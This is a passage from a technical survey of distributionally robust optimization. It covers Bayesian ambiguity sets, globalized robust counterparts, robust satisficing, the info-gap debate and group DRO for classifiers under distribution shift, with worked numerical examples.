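Choosing the radius with the best held-out score also brings back the optimizer's curse. If ten radii were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best score would be too optimistic by 1.54 standard errors on average, as in Smith and Winkler's example with ten equal options. The real bias is smaller because the scores all come from the same held-out data and share much of their error, but the chosen radius's score is still too optimistic on average.

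A good score on held-out data also does not make the certificate valid. The newsvendor whose demand could take any value placed the same order at every Wasserstein radius, so its held-out profit would be the same at each one. The certificate, however, falls by 10 for each unit of radius. A seller who wants to know how much profit to count on therefore needs the right radius, and held-out profits cannot help choose it.

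A decision-maker with plenty of data can set aside a further portion until the decision is final. The average loss on that portion is an unbiased estimate of the decision's expected loss, and an ordinary confidence interval around it gives an upper bound that depends on neither the radius nor the ambiguity set. For protection against sampling error alone, this may be simpler and tighter than any certificate in this literature. However, it uses up data, and the bound is available only after the decision has been chosen.

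### When the test data share the same omission

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they cannot show how the decision will perform if the source changes. In the running example, suppose the decision-maker can pay 0.1 for insurance that covers the part of any loss above 1. Only the unrecorded event causes such a loss. With a Wasserstein set based on the plain average distance, buying the insurance is the robust choice only if the radius is above about 0.6.

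Cross-validation splits the record into several parts and uses each in turn as the test data. In every part, insurance costs 0.1 and pays nothing. Any radius above 0.6 therefore scores worse than any radius below it, so cross-validation selects one that leaves the decision-maker uninsured. The bootstrap radius of 0.06 leads to the same choice. The true expected loss is about 10.5 without insurance and 0.6 with it. A longer record would probably prevent this mistake, but only if the event could appear in it.

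The same limit applies to the neural networks. Laplante and colleagues can generate fresh test data, but their true distribution is the one the simulator produces. In a cosmology application, they trained on 900 simulated universes and tested on another 100. Their method's stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies than the three alternatives' were. This is good evidence that the method handles a shortage of simulations, but the test does not show whether the simulator resembles the real universe.

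Blanchet and colleagues conclude that choosing a set for a change of source is "not purely a statistical problem", because it also depends on the decision-maker's attitude to possible changes. If there are a few observations from the new conditions, the set can be limited to distributions close to both the old and new data. Holding out a whole period or region, instead of randomly chosen observations, at least tests the decision against a change that has already happened.

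Blanchet and colleagues also describe a portfolio method that uses option prices, which imply a forecast of how much an asset's value will fluctuate. The method penalizes moves in past returns less when they are associated with high forecast volatility, so the worst case concentrates on changes that traders consider more plausible. Option prices add information that past returns lack, but the investor still has to choose the overall radius, and traders may also have overlooked an event that is missing from past returns.

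## Ambiguity sets built from Bayesian credible regions

A Bayesian decision-maker starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the candidate distributions before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that candidate, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. A 95% credible region is a set of candidates whose posterior probabilities total 95%. If this region is used as the ambiguity set, the certificate argument holds with the same probability.

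*Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gupta, 2015) argues that most decision-makers need less protection than this, and that a much smaller set is enough.

### A promise about each decision

Let θ be the list of numbers that determines the distribution, such as the probabilities of several categories of loss. Suppose the decision x must satisfy a constraint g(θ, x) ≤ 0, for instance that the expected loss stays below some limit. The robust version requires the constraint to hold for every θ in the ambiguity set. Gupta asks for the following guarantee, given the data:

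for each x that satisfies the robust constraint, the posterior probability that g(θ, x) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − ε

When the ambiguity set is a credible region, then with probability 1 − ε, no robustly feasible decision violates the true constraint. Gupta's guarantee applies to each decision separately. The set of distributions under which a given decision fails has probability at most ε, but this set can differ from one decision to the next, and the union of these sets may have probability close to 1.

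The posterior probability also differs in meaning from coverage, which Gupta illustrates with a manager who stocks many products and wants to limit stockouts. Coverage applies across products with the same true demand distribution but different sales records, while the posterior guarantee applies across products with the same sales record but different true demand distributions. If ε is 5%, the manager should expect stockouts on at most 5% of the products with the same sales record, provided that the prior accurately describes how demand varies across products. Gupta concedes that few real products share either a demand distribution or a sales record.

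### Why a much smaller set is enough

With plenty of data, the posterior is usually close to a normal distribution. Suppose θ has ten free parameters, and choose units in which the posterior errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the posterior mean μ to the true θ then follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Its 95th percentile is 18.3, so a 95% credible ball has a radius of √18.3, or 4.28. (In the original units the ball is an ellipsoid.)

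Now take a single linear constraint, v·θ ≤ t, where v has length 1. Expected loss gives a constraint of this kind, because it is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Over a ball of radius ρ, the largest value of v·θ is v·μ + ρ, so the robust constraint is:

v·μ + ρ ≤ t

Under the posterior, v·θ is normal with mean v·μ and standard deviation 1, so it is below v·μ + ρ with 95% probability when ρ is 1.645. The calculation is the same for every direction v and any number of parameters.

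| Free parameters | Radius of 95% credible ball | Radius needed for each linear constraint | Posterior probability that the smaller ball contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.80 | 1.645 | 56% |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.645 | 25% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 1.645 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 5.60 | 1.645 | about 2 in a million |

With ten parameters, the decision-maker is therefore almost certain that the smaller set excludes the true distribution, but still has 95% confidence in any one decision. This is possible because, as with the chi-square radius with one degree of freedom, only the error in direction v can break the constraint.

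This works even if the decision-maker chooses x after studying the data, because the posterior takes the data as given. But it can fail if the choice also uses other information about θ. Gupta constructs a case in which the probability of failure doubles to 2ε, and mentions held-out data as a realistic source of the problem. The probability could be far higher in ten dimensions, where someone who knew θ and picked the worst direction could break the constraint whenever θ lay outside the ball, which is about 99% of the time. A decision-maker who uses held-out data to pick between solutions should first update the posterior with those data.

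The constraint must also be concave in θ. Expected losses, probabilities of exceeding a limit and the average loss in the worst 10% of cases all qualify. Gupta proves that protecting against one convex constraint, a limit on the squared distance between θ and its true value, requires a set about as large as a credible region. This is expected because the constraint depends on the errors in all directions together.

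### How close a usable set can get

Gupta's main result is that, as data accumulate, the ellipsoid with radius 1.645 becomes essentially the smallest convex set with the guarantee for all concave constraints. A slightly larger copy of the ellipsoid satisfies the guarantee, and every convex set that satisfies it contains a slightly smaller copy. With finite data, a smallest set usually doesn't exist, and the 1.645 ellipsoid may not satisfy the guarantee.

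He therefore constructs larger sets whose guarantee holds at any sample size. One uses only the posterior mean and covariance, and has a radius of √(1/ε − 1), or 4.36 at 95%. That is 2.65 times the ideal radius, compared with 2.60 times for the credible region with ten parameters, so this set is smaller than the credible region only when there are more than ten parameters. At 99.9%, its radius is over ten times the ideal.

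His other set does better, but requires a known, finite list of outcomes. It contains every θ that satisfies:

Σ μᵢ log(μᵢ / θᵢ) ≤ log(1/ε) / τ₀

Here μᵢ is the posterior mean probability of outcome i, and τ₀ is the number of observations plus the prior counts, imaginary observations that express the prior. The set uses the reversed KL divergence from earlier, centred on the posterior mean instead of the sample. At 95% the radius is about 3.0/τ₀ for any number of outcomes, while the chi-square rule for ten outcomes gives about 8.5/n. In large samples the set is 1.49 times the ideal size in the normal units used above.

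### Portfolio tests

Gupta tested the sets on twelve US industry portfolios. The investor maximizes expected return while keeping the average loss in the worst 10% of months to at most 3%. The true distribution in the simulations gives equal probability to each of 72 actual months, and ε is 10%. He repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

Portfolios based on the sample average broke the risk limit about half the time, even with large samples. Those based on sets sized to contain the true distribution stayed within the limit, but often by holding no assets. With 300 observations, this happened in 81% of runs for the KL version and 51% for the chi-square version. Portfolios based on Gupta's smaller sets stayed within the limit in roughly 90% of runs or more, and earned returns fairly close to those of the sample-average portfolio. This is good evidence that a Bayesian guarantee can also hold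 over repeated samples, although the investor in these runs knew all 72 possible monthly outcomes.

That advantage disappeared in a historical test. Each month from March 1998 to December 2014, the investor assumed that the next month would repeat one of the previous 36. The risk limit was 6%.

| Method | Average monthly return | Average loss in worst 10% of months |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's KL set | 0.41% | 5.95% |
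| Gupta's chi-square set | 0.40% | 4.93% |
| KL set sized to contain the truth | −0.04% | 0.05% |
| Sample average | 0.52% | 8.72% |
| Equal weights, scaled to the limit | 0.59% | 7.94% |

Both of Gupta's sets stayed within the limit, even though the assumption was false in nearly every month. But the KL set did so by only 0.05 percentage points, and the worst tenth of this period is only about 20 months, so a slightly different history could have put it over. Gupta's theorem does not cover this case, so it can't explain the result.

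### When the family of models is wrong

Many Bayesian methods assume that the true distribution belongs to a simple family, such as the normal or exponential distributions. If it doesn't, then under fairly general conditions the posterior concentrates on the member of the family from which the truth has the smallest KL divergence as data accumulate. A narrow posterior therefore doesn't indicate how far this approximation is from the truth.

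Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, deal with this by placing a KL set of radius r around every member P_θ of the family. They find the worst-case expected loss over each of these sets, average the results over the posterior, and choose the decision with the lowest average:

min over x of { posterior average over θ of [ sup over Q within r of P_θ of L(x, Q) ] }

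In one test, demand follows a normal distribution cut off at zero, but the seller assumes it is exponential. The results below are averages over 200 datasets of 20 observations each.

| Method | Average radius | Order | Average cost | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average, no robustness | 0 | 16.2 | 32.2 | 833 |
| Radius just large enough to allow the best decision | 0.03 | 18.3 | 33.2 | 601 |
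| Radius meant to reach the truth | 0.34 | 24.4 | 38.6 | 479 |
| Sample average | – | 17.0 | 32.2 | 754 |
| Best order, knowing the truth | – | 17.4 | 31.0 | 641 |

The small radius, chosen in the same spirit as profile inference, reduces the variance by 28% and raises the average cost by 3%. A radius meant to include the true distribution raises the average cost far more and is also hard to estimate. In a second test, demand was exponential, so the family contained the true distribution, but the same method still gave an average radius of 0.18.

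With 20 observations, the wrong model did no better than the sample average, and a Wasserstein set based on squared distances offered a better trade-off between average cost and variance than the Bayesian method. When the assumed family was correct, the Bayesian method did better. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that it remains an open question which approach to use in general.

Their objective also does not guarantee an upper bound on the true expected loss. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two models, whose worst-case losses for some decision are 10 and 20. The objective equals their average, 15, but if the truth is the worst distribution around the second model, the expected loss is 20.

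Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, make this objection and return to a single ambiguity set, for which they propose two versions. One contains the distributions within a given KL divergence of the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of all the models weighted by the posterior. In the common model where demand is normal with unknown mean and variance, the usual prior gives a heavy-tailed predictive distribution, so the certificate for a loss that grows in proportion to demand is infinite at any positive radius.

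Their other set avoids this by limiting the posterior average of the divergence from Q to each model. For a normal model with known variance σ², and a posterior for the mean with centre m and variance s², the condition works out as:

KL divergence of Q from N(m, σ²) ≤ r − s²/(2σ²)

The set is thus an ordinary KL set whose radius is reduced by uncertainty about the mean. With a flat prior and n observations, the reduction is 1/(2n). If r is 0.1, the effective radius is 0.05 with ten observations and 0.095 with a hundred. At a fixed r, the set therefore shrinks as uncertainty about the mean grows, so r has to be larger in small samples to compensate.

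On the newsvendor problem, Dellaporta and colleagues report that their method trades off average cost and variance better than Shapiro's when both use few simulated draws. On real portfolio data, their method was comparably robust and ran faster. These gains come largely from avoiding a nested simulation. If the model family does not contain the true distribution, both sets end up centred on the family's closest member as data accumulate, and they contain the truth only if r exceeds the remaining divergence.

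Later work separates errors in the posterior from errors in the model of the data. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that many of these robust problems are approximately ordinary Bayesian problems with a penalty, which is a weighted sum of the expected cost's sensitivity to each kind of error. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) derives its ambiguity set from the posterior and the decision-maker's aversion to ambiguity, and handles a wrong model in a separate KL step. This division seems right, because the ambiguity set contracts as the posterior concentrates, but the error from a wrong model remains.

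### What the prior rules out

Gupta also tested bad priors. He added imaginary observations of a single month to 300 real ones, choosing a month that leads the investor to hold nothing if believed in strongly enough. The risk limit held at the intended rate with up to 174 imaginary observations, or 58% of the number of real ones. With about 300, the average return fell below that of the set sized to contain the truth. More data reduced the damage. However, all these priors gave some probability to every outcome that could occur.

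More data cannot correct a prior that gives an outcome zero probability. In the running example, suppose the decision-maker sorts the 100 recorded losses into ten equal bands and has no category for a loss of 1,000, which has a 1% chance of happening but is not in the record. Every candidate distribution then gives that loss zero probability, and so does the posterior, however long the record grows. If the loss does happen, the updated posterior is undefined because Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

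Making the prior uncertain doesn't necessarily help. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) guards against a wrong prior for a hidden parameter, and Shapiro and colleagues discuss a KL set around the posterior. But no distribution in a KL set can assign positive probability to an outcome that the set's centre gives zero probability, including the missing category.

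Adding an eleventh category for the event, and giving every category a prior count of 1, leaves the ten bands with 11 counts each and the event with 1, for a total of 111. The posterior mean probability of the event is 1/111, or 0.9%, and its 95% upper limit is about 2.7%. If the decision-maker knows that the event causes a loss of 1,000, the posterior mean of the expected loss is 9.5 and its upper limit is about 27. Gupta's KL set gives a certificate of about 51. The true expected loss is about 10.5, which is below both the upper limit and the certificate.

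These sensible figures depend on the prior count and on how the decision-maker sorts the ordinary losses. With a prior count of 0.1 for the event instead of 1, the upper limit falls to about 0.5%, half the true probability. If the event's count stays at 1 but the ordinary losses are sorted into a hundred bands instead of ten, each still with a prior count of 1, the event's mean probability drops to 1/201 and its upper limit to 1.5%. This happens only because the prior now contains ninety more imaginary observations of ordinary losses.

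As with the reversed KL set, the upper limit keeps falling as records accumulate, even if they could never have contained the event. With ten bands and a count of 1, the limit drops below the true 1% after 289 records. To prevent this, the decision-maker would have to model how the records were collected. The event's absence from a file that excludes it would then leave its probability at the prior value.

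## Limiting the damage when the truth lies outside the set

The methods so far choose which set of distributions to guard against, but none explicitly limits the loss if the true distribution lies outside that set. In 2006, Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed such a limit for robust optimization over data values.

Let U be the normal range of the uncertain data ζ, and let f(x, ζ) be the amount by which decision x violates a constraint. A value of zero or less means that the constraint holds. They require:

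f(x, ζ) ≤ α × dist(ζ, U), for every possible ζ

Inside the normal range the distance is zero, so no violation of the constraint is allowed. Outside it, the violation can grow by at most α per unit of distance. Suppose a network must keep delays below 20 milliseconds for traffic of up to 100 units, and α is 0.5 milliseconds per unit. Traffic of 160 units can then raise the delay to at most 50 milliseconds. The same approach caps the loss in the objective inside the range and limits how fast it can rise outside.

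Setting α to zero forces the constraint to hold for all possible data, while a very large α gives ordinary robust optimization. The decision-maker can also treat α as a variable and accept a worse result inside the range in exchange for a lower α. Different kinds of data can have different limits, so a network design might allow more disruption from a surge in international traffic than from one in domestic traffic.

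If f is linear in the data, the requirement splits into two conditions. The constraint must hold throughout U, and a unit change in ζ in any possible direction must not raise f by more than α. These conditions are sufficient because f is at most zero at the nearest point of U and rises by at most α per unit from there. They are also necessary because a steeper slope in any possible direction would break the limit far enough from U. The second condition doesn't involve U, so the decision-maker can set the normal range and the slope separately.

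Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, call this the globalized robust counterpart and recommend it for "soft" constraints, whose violation is undesirable but tolerable. It is less useful when any violation causes failure. For example, if a dam fails as soon as water flows over the top, limiting how far the water rises above the top does not prevent the failure.

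### Controlling a supply chain

The main application in the 2006 paper is systems that someone adjusts repeatedly in response to disturbances, such as a warehouse that reorders stock as demand fluctuates. Each order changes the stock levels on which later orders depend, so the system's behaviour is a complicated function of the ordering rule. Ben-Tal and colleagues run a disturbance-free model alongside the real system and base the orders on the difference between the two. That difference depends only on the disturbances and the starting state. The system's behaviour then becomes linear in the parameters of the rule, which makes the best rule much easier to compute.

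The slope limit can keep such a system stable. Suppose the rule guarantees that, after a fixed number of periods, the system's distance from its target is at most half the initial distance plus a multiple of the disturbances. After ten such cycles, the effect of the initial distance shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, however large that distance was.

A companion paper, *Control of Uncertainty-Affected Discrete Time Linear Systems via Convex Programming* (Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski, 2005), gives numerical results for a chain of three warehouses. Customers buy from the first warehouse, each warehouse orders from the next, and the third orders from a factory. Deliveries take two periods. The table shows the peak response, the largest sustained swing in the system's state (stock levels and orders in transit) per unit of swing in demand.

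| Recent differences used by the ordering rule | Peak response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23.07 |
| 1 | 5.21 |
| 2 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 2.38 |

The model is linear, so these figures apply to demand swings of any size. A swing of 10 could move the system by about 231 under the first rule and 24 under the last. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treat limits on similar responses as a special case of the globalized counterpart, in which the normal range contains only zero.

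The improvement looks larger than it would against a good competitor, because the first rule is a simple one that the researchers found by trying random numbers until the system was stable. But most of the gain comes from using only one or two recent differences, so making the system much less sensitive didn't require a complicated rule.

*Globalized Robust Optimization for Nonlinear Uncertain Inequalities* (Ben-Tal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to nonlinear constraints. It uses two sets of data values, one inside the other. The constraint must hold everywhere in the inner set. In the rest of the larger set it may be violated, but only up to a limit that depends on the distance from the inner set.

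### The slope that a Wasserstein solution already has

For distributions, a decision-maker who has solved an ordinary Wasserstein problem already has a limit of this kind. Let r be the radius, v the certificate and λ the price per unit of distance that attains the minimum in the dual. The certificate is λr plus an average that doesn't depend on which distribution is true. The argument behind the dual also works for a distribution P outside the set, with its own distance W(P, P̂) in place of r. Replacing λr with λ × W(P, P̂) gives:

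expected loss under P ≤ v + λ × (W(P, P̂) − r)

Suppose the certificate is 10, the multiplier λ is 2 and the radius is 0.5. If the true distribution is at a distance of 3 from the nominal one, its expected loss is at most 10 + 2 × 2.5 = 15. The multiplier is therefore the most that the loss bound can rise per unit of distance beyond the set.

In the running example, a radius of 0.03 around the hundred recorded losses gives a certificate of 0.53 and a slope of 1. The true distribution, with its 1% chance of losing 1,000, is about 10 away. The slope bound is then about 10.5, which is also the true expected loss, so the bound could not be any lower. The certificate alone was too low by a factor of 20. Using the slope bound requires knowing the distance, which the record does not show.

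If the distance is known, computing the certificate at that radius gives a bound at least as tight as the slope bound. As the radius grows, the certificate of a fixed decision rises along a curve that never gets steeper, so the slope bound, which follows the tangent at r, never falls below the curve. The slope is most useful when the distance is unknown, because it shows how much a decision depends on the radius being right.

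Liu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Globalized Distributionally Robust Counterpart*, let the decision-maker set the slope γ in advance. Their constraint allows no expected violation for distributions in the ambiguity set, and at most γ times the distance to the set for any other distribution. In the Wasserstein dual, the only change is that λ may not exceed γ, so the problem is no harder to solve. The cap has no effect if the ordinary solution has a λ below γ.

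In one of their examples, someone sets aside a reserve to cover the average of ln ξ. The nominal distribution puts ξ at 0.5, and the radius is 0.5. The worst case in the set has ξ equal to 1, where ln ξ is 0, so the ordinary solution needs no reserve, and its slope is 1. Capping the slope at 0.5 raises the reserve to 0.19. If ξ turns out to be 3, which is 2 beyond the set, the shortfall falls from 1.10 to 0.91, within the allowance of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The decision-maker has to hold the larger reserve even if the true distribution is in the set.

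Such a requirement can make decisions more or less cautious, depending on what it replaces. Liu and colleagues keep the original set and add a condition outside it, which can only make the decision more cautious. Ding, Huang and Wang (2020), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework*, want decisions based on moment sets to be less cautious, so they allow limited violations where the ordinary method allows none.

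### Why KL divergence gives no limit for new events

The same derivation works for KL divergence, where θ is the price per unit of divergence:

expected loss under Q ≤ v + θ × (D(Q‖P̂) − r)

If P̂ is the empirical distribution of a sample and Q gives any probability to an unrecorded event, D(Q‖P̂) and the bound are both infinite. For the hundred recorded losses, a radius of 0.02 gives a θ of only about 1.4, but the bound is infinite for the true distribution because it includes the unrecorded event.

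### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, dispense with the radius. The decision-maker names an acceptable expected loss τ, which must be at least the lowest average loss achievable on the sample. The method then finds the decision with the smallest k such that:

expected loss under P − τ ≤ k × distance(P, P̂), for every distribution P

Long and colleagues call the smallest such k the fragility of the decision. They argue that a target is easier to choose than a radius because it is in the same units as the objective. A manager who can't say whether a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 is large may still know that costs 5% above the historical minimum are acceptable.

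They tested the method on a portfolio problem and a network lot-sizing problem, in which a firm stocks several locations before it knows the demand at each. They report that it reduced the optimizer's curse more than ordinary robust optimization did, and that its solutions performed better out of sample on a variety of measures. These results support the claim that a target can be a practical substitute for a radius, but two problems chosen by the method's inventors cannot show that using a target usually works better.

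The running example shows one advantage of considering every distribution. Cross-validation led the decision-maker to turn down insurance that costs 0.1 and covers the part of any loss above 1. Suppose the decision-maker instead uses robust satisficing with the Wasserstein distance and accepts an average loss of 0.7. Without insurance, k is 1, because moving a small probability to a very large loss raises the expected loss by almost exactly the distance moved. With insurance, the loss never exceeds 1.1, and k falls to 0.8. The decision-maker therefore buys the insurance.

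However, a decision-maker following this method would also pay 0.1 for insurance that covers only losses above one million, because it reduces k from 1 to 0.9999999 and the criterion does not account for whether such losses can happen. The decision-maker has to prevent this by limiting the possible outcomes.

A version of the newsvendor problem shows another weakness. Papers cost 2 and sell for 10, recorded demand is always 100, and future demand could be any non-negative number. Here the target is a profit, and k limits the shortfall per unit of distance.

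| Target profit | Order | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 10 |
| 600 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 50 | 5 |

A seller with a target of 600 orders 75 papers. An order of 100 would earn 800 if demand stayed at 100, but its k for the same target is 8, because with no demand it falls 800 short of the target over a distance of 100. By ordering 75, the seller gives up 200 if demand stays at 100 in order to lose 50 less if demand disappears. At a distance W from the recorded distribution, the larger order guarantees an expected profit of 800 − 10W and the smaller one 600 − 7.5W, so the larger order has the better guarantee at every distance below 80.

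This happens because the criterion does not reward exceeding the target. The criterion may suit a seller who must earn 600 to stay in business and gains little from earning more. Someone who wants a high profit should compare several targets and look at both the whole guarantee and its slope.

### A comparison under changed conditions

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compared Wasserstein sets with robust satisficing when the true distribution differs from the one that produced the data. They derived upper bounds on how much more a decision loses under the true distribution than the best possible decision would.

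Let L be the steepest slope of the loss and W the distance between the old and new distributions. If the decision-maker minimizes the average loss on the sample, the shift adds at most L × W to the bound. With an ambiguity set, the shift adds L times the distance from the set to the new distribution, because the set already covers part of the shift. With robust satisficing, the shift adds k × W, where k is less than L. Both robust methods also add a penalty that grows with the amount of robustness.

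Suppose L is 2, the radius is 1 and k is 1.2. At a distance of 2, the shift adds 2 for the ambiguity set and 2.4 for robust satisficing. At a distance of 5, it adds 8 for the ambiguity set and 6 for robust satisficing. Leaving the penalties aside, the ambiguity set does better when its radius covers most of the shift, and robust satisficing when the shift goes far beyond the radius.

An ambiguity set does better than robust satisficing when the decision-maker knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the radius can be set to the known size. If the decision-maker knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can do better. Simulations of a newsvendor with two products supported both conclusions.

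They also studied a lot-sizing problem in which demand rises by an uncertain amount. A firm can order stock in advance, or move stock between locations and place emergency orders once it knows the demand. When advance orders were relatively cheap, robust satisficing had a lower total cost than using an ambiguity set if the firm had greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive, and robust satisficing eventually did worse if the firm had overestimated the rise.

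These comparisons give both methods partial information about the shift. Li and colleagues note that without any such information, reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible. They also cite work by Wang and co-authors showing that, for a class of convex problems, the two methods select the same decision for some choice of radius and target. The practical difference is therefore mainly which parameter the decision-maker can set more sensibly. Someone with a good estimate of the shift's size should probably use a radius, while someone who knows only what loss is acceptable has more reason to use a target.

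### Penalizing distance from a set of models

Economists have developed a similar rule for decision-makers who have several models and suspect that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set S of models that each have some substantive justification, such as different theories of inflation. The decision-maker also considers distributions outside S, but gives them less weight the further they are from the nearest model. In terms of losses, the rule with KL divergence minimizes:

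sup over P of [ expected loss under P − θ × (smallest divergence of P from a model in S) ]

If J is the minimum, then for every distribution P, the expected loss of the chosen decision is at most J plus θ times the divergence of P from S. This is a globalized counterpart for the objective, with S as the normal range and θ as the slope. A lower θ means less trust in the models. As θ grows, the penalty excludes departures from S, and the rule becomes the ordinary worst case over the models.

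Suppose every model in S assigns equal probability to a project losing 0 or 5.8, for an expected loss of 2.9. The alternative is a certain loss of 3. The ordinary worst-case rule selects the project. With θ = 10, raising the probability of the larger loss to 60% adds 0.58 to the expected loss and incurs a penalty of only about 0.20. Under the most damaging distribution, the project's expected loss minus the penalty is 3.31, so the decision-maker takes the certain loss instead. Adding models to S would not lead to this choice if they all assigned the same probabilities.

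The rule follows from axioms about preferences. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, these don't determine whether the models are close to the truth. The KL version also gives no weight to any event that has zero probability under every model in S. The general theory allows other measures of distance, so a decision-maker who fears unmodelled events can choose one that keeps distributions giving those events positive probability at a finite distance.

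### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty, also starts with an acceptable result. The decision-maker surrounds a best estimate with larger and larger sets of possible values. The robustness of a decision is the size of the largest set within which its result is always acceptable, and the decision-maker chooses the most robust decision. For the newsvendor with an estimated demand of 100 and a required profit of 600, an order of 75 is acceptable as long as demand is at least 75, so its robustness is 25. An order of 100 is acceptable only if demand is at least 80, so its robustness is 20.

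Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, objects in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and other papers that info-gap theory measures robustness only around the estimate. Suppose the estimate of demand is 100, and one decision gives an acceptable result only for demand between 75 and 125. Another is acceptable at every level of demand except between 78 and 80. The first has a robustness of 25 and the second only 20, so the first ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though the second is acceptable at almost every level of demand. Measuring robustness this way seems particularly bad when uncertainty is severe, because the estimate may then be far from the truth. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a form of Wald's maximin rule, which its proponents deny.

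Ben-Haim answers that the sets grow without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to a region chosen in advance. Info-gap theory measures how large an error each decision can tolerate, so the decision-maker doesn't have to say how large the error could be, as ordinary worst-case analysis requires. The decision-maker can also plot robustness against the required result to see how much robustness would increase if the requirement were lowered.

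This is a good reason to calculate robustness when nobody can put a bound on the error. But it doesn't answer Sniedovich's main objection, because the calculation stops at the smallest error that causes a failure. A robustness of 25 is reassuring only if demand is unlikely to differ from the estimate by more than 25, and under severe uncertainty we lack the information to judge that.

Robust satisficing avoids part of the objection because it limits the loss at every distance. In the example, the second decision's failure between 78 and 80 would matter little if the shortfall there were small. But robust satisficing still measures distance from the sample and allows a larger loss the further away the truth is. If the sample is far from the truth, a disastrous loss may still fall within the limit.

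### Deviations that the distance does not measure

A slope is useful only if the distance measures the change that actually happens. The insurance example depends on the Wasserstein distance. With KL divergence, no distribution at a finite distance includes a loss above 1, so the insurance never pays out under any of them, and the robust satisficing solution is to go without it at any target.

A slope's meaning also depends on the distance chosen. The uninsured decision has a slope of 1 per unit of Wasserstein distance. With the reversed KL divergence, a radius of 0.019 and losses capped at 1,000, the same decision has a slope of about 980 per unit of divergence, although the danger is unchanged. A decision-maker can compare the slopes of two decisions under one distance, but a low slope means little without some idea of how far the truth might move in those units.

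Some changes don't affect the distance. The supply chain's response of 2.38 limits the effect of swings in demand, assuming deliveries take exactly two periods. If they start taking three, the distribution of demand stays the same, so its distance from the nominal one remains zero. But the ordering rule may perform much worse or even become unstable, and the calculated slope does not limit the damage. To cover this risk, the designer would have to include delivery time in the uncertain data from the start.

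## Classifiers that meet a shift their ambiguity set did not include

A classifier trained on photographs can learn to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them. Its average error is then low, because most waterbirds in the photographs are on water, but it fails on the few that are on land. A KL set protects against this imprecisely. Suppose 56 of 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. To include the uniform distribution on those 56, the set needs a radius of log(4,795/56), or about 4.45. At that radius it also includes the uniform distribution on any other 56 photographs, such as the blurriest, and training has to guard against all of these distributions.

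The numbers come from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto new backgrounds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), in which the user chooses the shifts to guard against by dividing the training data into groups. The groups here are the four combinations of bird type and background, and the ambiguity set contains every mixture of them.

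### Training for the worst group

The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss, and that loss is the certificate. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss on the example), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
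3. Adjust the classifier to reduce its loss on the example, by a step proportional to the group's weight.

If four groups each have a weight of 0.25, η is 0.1 and the group's loss is 2, its weight rises to about 0.29. Groups on which the classifier keeps doing badly therefore gain influence over its training. Training with the algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges for convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

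They also tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the classifier has to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. The table gives accuracy on test photographs.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
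| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong regularization | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong regularization | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Without strong regularization, the networks classified almost every training photograph correctly, including those in the rarest group. The worst group's training loss was then close to zero, which left group DRO almost nothing to improve. But 56 photographs are a poor sample of waterbirds on land. The set used in training contains mixtures of recorded photographs, so the group's true distribution lies outside it, and a certificate near zero says little about new photographs. (Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ordinary training in this setting. That is right for CelebA, but on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 percentage points.)

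Regularization here means a penalty on large network weights, which Sagawa and colleagues made 10,000 times the usual size for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The network can then no longer fit every photograph, so the training method determines which ones it gets wrong. Ordinary training did poorly on the rare group. Even on the Waterbirds training data, its worst-group accuracy was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Stopping training after one pass through the data had a similar effect.

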